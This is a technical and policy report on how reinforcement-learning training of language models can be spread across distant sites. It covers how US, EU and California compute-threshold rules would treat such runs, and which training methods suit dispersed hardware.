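*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says that policy debates often confuse distributed runs with decentralised ones. It calls a run distributed if one organization coordinates it across several distant sites, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. A run is decentralised if a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates them centrally. INTELLECT-2 falls in between. Outsiders generated its rollouts, but Prime Intellect assigned the tasks and ran the learner, so a regulator would have known which organization to contact.

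As Kryś and colleagues emphasize, spreading training across sites doesn't reduce the amount of compute a model takes. Very few organizations had enough compute when the US Department of Commerce last estimated the number. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds.

The assumptions about sites are weaker. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers had more than 100 megawatts in 2023, a list short enough for a regulator to work through. A useful rollout site may need only 1 or 2 megawatts, even for a very large model, and far more buildings have that much power.

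However, even when training happens on a single giant campus, a regulator who has found the site still needs the operator's records. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite image of a data center does not reveal which models its chips are training, or whether they are training any. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for identifying training this way.

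### The repealed US order and the rule that would have followed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained three tests, and location mattered in two of them. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set these conditions until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them:

1. **Models.** A company had to report a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The test had no condition about location.
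2. **Clusters.** An owner had to report a cluster of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" if their network ran at over 100 gigabits a second and they could do 10²⁰ operations a second. This would take about 100,000 H200s if one counts operations on 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers.
3. **Foreign customers.** The order told the Department of Commerce to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report certain training runs by foreign customers. By default, a run qualified only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster like the one in the second test.

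Under the third test, a run of any size could go unreported if no single site was big enough. The order also didn't specify whether generating rollouts counts as training.

In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule that would have dropped the cluster test's single-data-center requirement and raised its network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. Machines in different buildings could then have counted as one cluster if the connection between them was fast enough. Rollout sites would normally still have counted separately, because their links can be far slower than the threshold. Two campuses joined by private fiber for pretraining might have counted as one cluster, depending on whether such fiber is "data center networking."

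The proposal also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave RL from human feedback as an example. This clearly covers the learner and probably covers the rollout workers, since they generate the data it learns from, but the definition does not mention generation. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months.

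President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, four months after the proposal. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight and requires no license or advance approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The EU and state thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on the total compute used to train a model, regardless of where the chips are. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities," and its provider has to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

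The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says the total includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Rollouts fit this description well, though the recital doesn't name them.

It is less clear whether discarded rollouts count. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that tell providers to count the compute that contributes directly to weight updates, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A rollout the learner discards does not contribute to an update, at least not directly. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

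A developer who starts from someone else's model faces a separate test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a developer becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which it describes as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. Developers who do reach it have to document only their own changes and the new training data.

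RL can easily reach this limit. Cursor's own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the limit. Cursor would stay under the limit only if almost 90% of that compute did not count, though the limit would not apply if Composer 2 is too specialized to be a general-purpose model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is more explicit about RL. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't depend on location. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a volunteer project would be exempt from them however large its model. New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

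### One run under each rule

Suppose a developer takes a base model that another company trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and runs RL on it for 100 days with 200,000 H200s. The learner uses about 33,000 of them at one site, and the other 167,000 generate rollouts at ten sites of equal size. Suppose the learner's chips reach 30% of their maximum speed and the chips generating rollouts reach 5%.

The learner then does 0.86 × 10²⁶ operations and the workers do 0.72 × 10²⁶. Since training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, the learner must be training on only 40% of the generated text.

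| What counts as training | Operations in the RL run |
|---|---|
| The learner's work | 0.86 × 10²⁶ |
| The learner's work and the rollouts it used | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| The learner's work and all rollouts | 1.58 × 10²⁶ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ falls between the first two rows, so the developer's duties can depend on whether rollouts count.

| Rule | Does location matter? | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
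| US order of 2023, models | No | Reportable if either the base model's compute or the rollouts count |
| US order of 2023, clusters | Yes | No site is big enough |
| US order of 2023, foreign customers | Yes | Not reportable, because no site is big enough |
| US proposal of 2024, training runs | No | Reportable only if the rollouts count |
| US proposal of 2024, clusters | Only through network speed | No cluster is big enough, unless very fast links join the sites |
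| EU threshold of 10²⁵ | No | Above the threshold by any count |
| EU one-third test | No | The developer becomes a provider only if the rollouts count |
| California's threshold of 10²⁶ | No | Above the threshold, since the base model and RL count together |

In the cluster tests, the learner's site can do 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and each rollout site can do 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Counting 8-bit operations instead doubles these figures, but each site still falls below the 10²⁰ threshold. The same chips in one building would do 2 × 10²⁰ and exceed it.

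Of the rules in the table, only the US cluster and foreign-customer tests depend on where the chips are, and neither is in force. For the other rules, the bigger uncertainty is how to count generating rollouts. A regulator could easily fix this by stating whether rollouts count and, if so, whether discarded ones do too.

A regulator that estimates compute from the number of chips would also get the wrong answer. If it assumed that all 200,000 GPUs ran at the learner's 30% utilization, it would get 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the true figure. This method works fairly well for pretraining because all the chips do similar work, but for RL the regulator has to know how many chips were generating rollouts and how efficiently they ran.

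### How worried regulators should be

Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, think fears about dispersed training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data center compute to train a frontier model, even with all their locations combined. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies already collect data on how much compute their customers use.

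The article adds that secret construction is unlikely, because each data center would still be too large to hide and connecting them would require big fiber projects that are easy to notice.

This last point is convincing for pretraining but much weaker for RL, as Transformer recognizes. Rollout sites can be small and can use existing links. The argument about ownership still holds because it doesn't depend on the type of training. A company with 200,000 GPUs has bought or rented them from somebody, whatever it does with them. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers still understood too little about the new kind of RL to be sure where it would lead.

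Kryś and colleagues are more worried, mainly about training runs that nobody controls. Some proposals would require that authorities be able to shut down dangerous models, but if a network had no central organizer, authorities would have no obvious person or place to approach. Kryś and colleagues also say that no training network was fully decentralized when they wrote, and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead because these companies can adopt any useful method smaller groups invent.

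An RL run like INTELLECT-2 is easier to stop than that worst case because authorities only need to shut down the learner, which has a known operator. The outside workers would keep their copies of the model, but the copies still need suitable hardware to run. Kryś and colleagues note that serving an open model to many users takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters, which most people can't afford.

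Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced through large data centers can only reach models too large to train over the internet. The size of internet training networks therefore sets a lower limit on the size of model these rules can control.

A regulator that relied on inspecting large sites could soon miss some models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but probably few above California's threshold of 10²⁶. The largest models pretrained over the internet by the end of 2025 took up to about 6 × 10²³ operations, a seventeenth of the EU threshold. At Templar's speed at the time, a network would pass the EU threshold in about 130 days and California's in three and a half years.

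RL could bring such a network past a threshold sooner, because it can start from a published model. If the law adds the base model's compute to the network's own, a little extra training may be enough. The threshold is also least informative in these cases. A model just above 10²⁵ operations because its base was already close may be little more capable than the base, as INTELLECT-2's results showed.

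### Rules that do not depend on location

The simplest response is to count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. The EU and California already do this. In a permissionless run, the organizer of the learner is the natural party to report the total. It doesn't control the outside machines, but it can estimate their compute from the number of tokens it received, though it would have to add an estimate for attempts that workers abandoned.

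A reporting duty works only if the reports are true. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. This weakness also applies to training at a single campus, but the records for a dispersed run may belong to several companies, so an auditor has more to collect and compare.

**Cloud providers** hold many of those records. For billing, they already track how many chips a customer uses, for how long and over what kind of network, and Ansari rates monitoring based on this data as possible today. Governments could also require providers to verify who their large customers are. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, which Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and flag customers approaching a threshold, without looking at their data or code.

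The main gap is that each provider sees only its own part of a run. Ruan and colleagues' price comparison showed that a developer may have good reasons to use several providers, so regulators would need a way to combine the providers' records. Companies that own their chips would have to report separately. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, says the AI Act barely considers cloud and model platforms, although they could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information.

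Software that recognizes AI training from a machine's activity is less useful here. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative settings. But generating rollouts is inference, the same kind of work as answering users' questions, so the software may not identify their purpose. A declaration from the customer, backed by an audit, would be more informative.

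**A chip registry** would record who owns each advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their options. It would work well for a company with ten sites, because moving chips between them doesn't change the company's total. Meters built into the chips could also count operations. Ansari says nobody has a working version suitable for regulation, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years until enough chips have the meters.

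Another option in the 2024 paper, limiting how fast chips can communicate with one another to make very large training runs impractical, would fit RL badly. The limit would constrain pretraining and the learner, but a rollout worker with eight chips could work as before if those eight could still have fast connections to one another. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls focus more on connections inside a server and on memory speed. Both affect rollout workers directly, since generation spends much of its time reading memory.

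None of these measures would reach thousands of consumer graphics cards. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules because monitoring it would intrude on the privacy of ordinary people. A registry of data-center chips would have missed the RTX 3090s that could join INTELLECT-2. If networks of home machines ever trained dangerous models, governments would have to regulate the organizers or the models instead.

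**Testing the finished model** doesn't require knowing where it was trained. The UK's AI Security Institute already evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, and the repealed US order required companies to report the results of their safety tests. Tests also help where compute is a poor guide to risk. CERRE argues that the EU's compute threshold may quickly become a poor guide as developers get more out of fine-tuning and small specialized models.

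Evaluators can't test a model they don't know about, so a government that relies on tests still needs a way to learn which models exist. Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm during training or a company's internal use. In a permissionless run, even a test during training comes too late to keep a dangerous model from outsiders.

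## Testing whether a new training method can still be spread out

Training methods can change within months, while a data center takes years to plan and build. A developer planning to use scattered sites therefore needs a way to tell whether a new method would still work across them.

A training method is easy to spread across data centers if generating rollouts takes most of the compute, weight updates are small, the policy can still learn from stale rollouts, and a small site can hold a full copy of it.

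### A checklist with rough thresholds

| Condition | What to measure | Suits scattered sites | Favors one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation takes most of the compute | Generation ratio in chip-hours | Above 3 | Below 1 |
| Updates are small to send | Share of the workers' weights that change per update | Below 5% | Above a third |
| Learning tolerates stale rollouts | Longest delay at which a full-length run stays stable | 4 updates or more | Less than 1 update |
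| One copy fits at a small site | Memory for the weights and the rollouts in progress | One server with eight GPUs | Many servers that need fast links to one another |

At a ratio of 3, three quarters of the chip-hours can move off the learner's site, while at 1 only half can. The limit is a third because at that point a simply encoded delta update is as big as a full checkpoint. These thresholds are only a starting point, since most of the evidence for them comes from models with fewer than 100 billion weights.

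A developer can often work around a failed condition. Faster links help if the updates are large or the rollouts are too stale, and a policy that needs many servers can still run at several large campuses. But if the learner does most of the computation, faster links don't change that, so it makes sense to check the generation ratio first.

### Methods that need more generation

The first row of the table below is the imaginary run described earlier, in which generation takes 40 chip-hours and the learner takes 15. Each other row shows that run with one change.

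| Change | Generation | Learner | Ratio | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | 27% |
| The policy solves 1% of attempts | 269 | 15 | 18 | 5% |
| The policy solves 0.1% of attempts | 2,519 | 15 | 168 | 0.6% |
| Repeated sampling to estimate values | 760 | 15 | 51 | 2% |
| A critic as large as the policy | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | 43% |
| The learner uses every rollout twice | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | 43% |

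**Rare rewards** raise the ratio because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the policy solves a share $p$ of its attempts and each group has 16, the workers must generate an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}}$$

groups for each useful one. This is 1.2 groups at a success rate of 10%, 6.7 at 1% and 63 at 0.1%. The returning traffic doesn't have to grow as much, because a trusted site can score its own rollouts and discard the useless groups before sending anything.

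Filtering can move the ratio either way. INTELLECT-2 skips useless groups, which Jaghouar and colleagues describe as convenient because it gives outside machines more to do. Removing unsuitable tasks before the run leaves them less to do during it. In a preliminary experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, rewards barely improved on the original set of mathematics problems, but rose significantly after the team kept only problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. This kind of filtering is easy to spread out because the model's weights stay fixed. Testing 285,000 tasks eight times each takes about 2.3 million attempts, as many as 557 steps of INTELLECT-2.

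**Repeated sampling** estimates how promising a half-finished attempt is by having the policy generate several continuations from the same point and averaging their scores. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens, and the workers generate four continuations after every 1,000 tokens, at nine points. If each completed attempt is also 10,000 tokens long, the continuations add 180,000 tokens, so the workers generate 19 times as many tokens as before. The learner still trains only on the original rollout. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest a method of this kind, VinePPO, for future dispersed runs, but did not test it in INTELLECT-2.

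**Longer agentic tasks** usually raise the ratio too. In the bug-fixing test by Zhu and colleagues, the ratio was above 16, measured in GPU-hours and including the time GPUs spent waiting. Tool outputs partly offset this increase, because the learner also has to process them.

Long tasks also make staleness harder to control. If the learner updates every five minutes, an hour-long rollout spans 12 updates, which is too many for ordinary GRPO. The developer then has to load new weights during rollouts or use a method that tolerates longer delays.

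### Methods that get more from each rollout

In on-policy distillation, a second model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given to each token in the policy's finished rollout. The learner then moves the policy's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This per-token feedback is much more detailed than GRPO's, which is one score for the whole rollout. Distillation can also teach the policy something from a task on which every attempt failed.

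This lowers the generation ratio if the run would otherwise discard many rollouts. Suppose the imaginary run discards half of its rollouts, so generation takes 80 chip-hours and the ratio is 5.3. If a teacher makes every rollout useful, the ratio falls to 2.7. Using fewer attempts per task does not lower the ratio by itself, because the learner then also has less text to process.

The teacher's weights stay fixed, so it needs no weight sync. It can run at any site large enough to hold it if it returns only a grade for each chosen token, which takes about 4 bytes. Returning its probabilities for a full vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, at 2 bytes each, would take 300 kilobytes per token, or 40 terabytes for a batch of 134 million tokens, so the teacher would have to run next to the learner.

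Cursor used a related technique for Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, when the policy made an incorrect tool call, Cursor added a hint about better tools to its context, then used the correct output this produced to teach the policy to respond correctly without the hint. Cursor also kept the ordinary rewards, and Cursor's own training took a larger share of the compute than it had for Composer 2. The better feedback therefore did not make RL a smaller part of the project, but the published figures don't separate generation from learning.

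Learned value models, or critics, lower the ratio by giving the learner a second model to train. A critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the learner's work. For a policy with a trillion weights, it would also need 18 more terabytes of memory, or 128 more H200s. The rollout workers don't need a copy, because the critic can score the text after it reaches the learner.

It is unclear whether a critic is worth this extra work. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that usually has a critic, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. PPO did slightly better with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights (55.1% accuracy against 54.2%), but GRPO did better with a Llama model of 8 billion (51.3% against 42.8%). These results give developers little reason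 to go back to critics, though a short arithmetic puzzle is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of turns, where a critic might help more.

The learner can also reuse old rollouts. In the public-internet test of PULSE, Miahi and Belilovsky stored rollouts in a replay buffer. New ones arrived about every 6 minutes, and the learner made up to 8 updates in that time. It sampled newer rollouts more often and deleted the oldest. A rollout that stayed in the buffer for two of these periods could be 16 updates old, so the staleness budget limits how long the developer can keep reusing rollouts.

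Reuse leaves less work for distant sites, but it also makes a dispersed run more robust, because the learner can keep training on stored data if a link fails.

### Methods that change more of the weights

Delta updates are small because RL uses low learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky saw this at the start of their runs. As the learning rate rose from zero to 0.000003 over 20 updates, the share of weights that stayed the same in each update fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then settled between 99% and 99.5%. Stale rollouts made much less difference. When the workers generated new rollouts only once every 32 updates, more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same in each update.

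The next table extends the BF16 rounding rule to higher learning rates, using the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky measured in five models.

| Learning rate | Size below which a weight can easily change | Share of weights below that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.00077 | 2% to 5% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0077 | Less than half |
| 0.0003 | 0.077 | More than 95% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the real shares would probably be lower because successive updates often cancel out. But at 100 times the usual RL learning rate, a rate at the low end for pretraining, delta updates would probably save almost nothing.

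This matters if RL moves into pretraining. A developer might, for example, reward a model for writing out reasoning that helps it predict the next passage of ordinary text. If such a run kept pretraining's learning rate, the workers would need the full weights at every sync. With a trillion weights in BF16 and an update every 5 minutes, each site would need a link of 53 gigabits a second. A company with its own fiber could manage that, but a developer renting GPUs from several clouds could not. Syncing once an hour would take only 4.4 gigabits a second, but the workers' weights would be up to 12 updates old.

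A new optimizer, such as Muon, could have a similar effect. To test an optimizer or a higher learning rate with little compute, a developer can save two successive versions of the model in the format the workers use and count the weights that differ.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) would remove most of the traffic between sites. The method tries random changes to the weights and keeps more of the changes that score well. It calculates no gradients, so it has no learner in the usual sense. One update works as follows:

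1. Every worker starts with the same weights and the same random number generator.
2. Each worker takes a different seed, generates a small random change to the weights from it, and applies the change to its copy.
3. The worker attempts the tasks with the altered policy and reports the score.
4. Every worker receives all the scores, regenerates the others' random changes from their seeds, and applies the same combined update to the original weights.

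In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\varepsilon_n$ is the random change that worker $n$ tried, $Z_n$ is that worker's score relative to the average, $N$ is the number of changes tried (the population), and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If one worker raises a weight and scores above average, and another lowers it and scores below average, both results push the weight up.

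The workers send only seeds and scores, never weights, gradients or text. At 8 bytes per seed and 4 per score, a population of 30 exchanges 360 bytes per update, and a population of a million exchanges about 12 megabytes. Fireworks AI's average delta update for a trillion-weight model is more than 1,700 times as big as that 12-megabyte exchange. The traffic does not grow with the model's size. A worker that missed ten updates can catch up from ten lists of seeds and scores.

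ES also needs little memory. Qiu and colleagues change the weights one layer at a time, so a worker needs memory for only the policy and about one extra layer. But all workers must apply the same scores to the same version of the policy, so a slow worker delays the rest unless they all omit its score. In a permissionless run, a bare score would be easy to fake, so validators would need the rollouts behind it or have to repeat the attempts.

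Giving every worker a completely different set of weights is slow on GPUs. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* with EGGROLL, which builds each random change from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, a worker then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and many altered policies can share most of the calculation. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference.

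Results on language models have been promising but inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues used a population of only 30 and reached 66.8% on Countdown with the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 61.2% with the 8-billion-weight Llama model, about 10 points or more above PPO and GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not find the same advantage on Countdown. With similar compute, their ES results were within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. They suggest that the earlier gap may have come from differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the evaluation.

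Their more serious finding is that ES made models lose abilities they already had. They attribute this to ES making larger changes and spreading them over more of the weights, according to the summary in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). However, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting result comes from a small training set, one model, one task and one benchmark of other abilities. The model may have overfitted to its few training examples.

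EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) test each change once and compare its score with the average of the others, so they can try twice as many changes with the same number of attempts. In 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion weights, their version was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none. With the 14-billion-weight model, it gained 7.9 points on GSM8K and 8.1 on MATH-500 in the same training time. The comparison is with EGGROLL, so it doesn't show whether ES now beats GRPO.

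Noise may be the biggest obstacle to using ES on larger models. Kaya and Hashemi calculate how far the estimated direction is from the true gradient, assuming that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights. For one block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the expected squared error is about 16.8 million times the squared length of the gradient, divided by the population (the number of random changes tried). Even with a population of one million, the expected squared error is about 17 times the squared length of the gradient.

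ES nevertheless works with a population of 30. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites a possible explanation, that only a few directions in the weights matter much in fine-tuning. Pretraining may be harder in this respect. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent language model with ES, using populations of up to 1,048,576. The model predicted text slightly better than a Transformer trained with gradients (3.40 bits per byte versus 3.58), but the two had different designs and number formats.

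ES meets the checklist's bandwidth and memory conditions better than any other method here. If it worked as well as GRPO on frontier models, a slow internet connection would be enough to link the sites. So far, the evidence only covers models with up to 14 billion weights, which are far too small to justify planning a frontier run around ES.

### Will generation's share keep growing?

Jaghouar and colleagues expect that it will, because harder tasks yield fewer useful rollouts. They think this will make it possible to train models with hundreds of billions of weights on many kinds of hardware around the world. They also suggest training separate models on different subjects and merging them, which they say could allow about ten times as much compute. They had not tested this idea, and each model would need its own learner.

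One weakness of the forecast is that developers gain more from reducing generation as it becomes a larger share of their costs. They can lower the ratio by choosing tasks better, reusing rollouts, adding a teacher or buying faster inference software. INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 is also weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from one project whose organizers wanted to give outside machines as much work as possible.

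Epoch AI likewise expects much of the compute in a real 10-gigawatt run to go to synthetic data and RL rollouts. But it warns that "a new advance could upend this balance" in favor of centralized sites, without saying what that advance might be. Of the methods above, RL at pretraining learning rates would do the most to bring back the need for fast links. Critics and heavy reuse of rollouts would make the learner larger. Either change would hurt a developer who depends on small rented sites, but would not stop a company with several well-connected campuses.

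The ratio will probably stay above 1 for hard tasks with many turns, since generation is slow and many attempts fail. Whether it will stay at 5 is much less certain. A fall from 5 to 1 would triple the learner's share of a run's power, so a developer choosing a site for the learner today should look for one that can grow to about three times the size current methods require.
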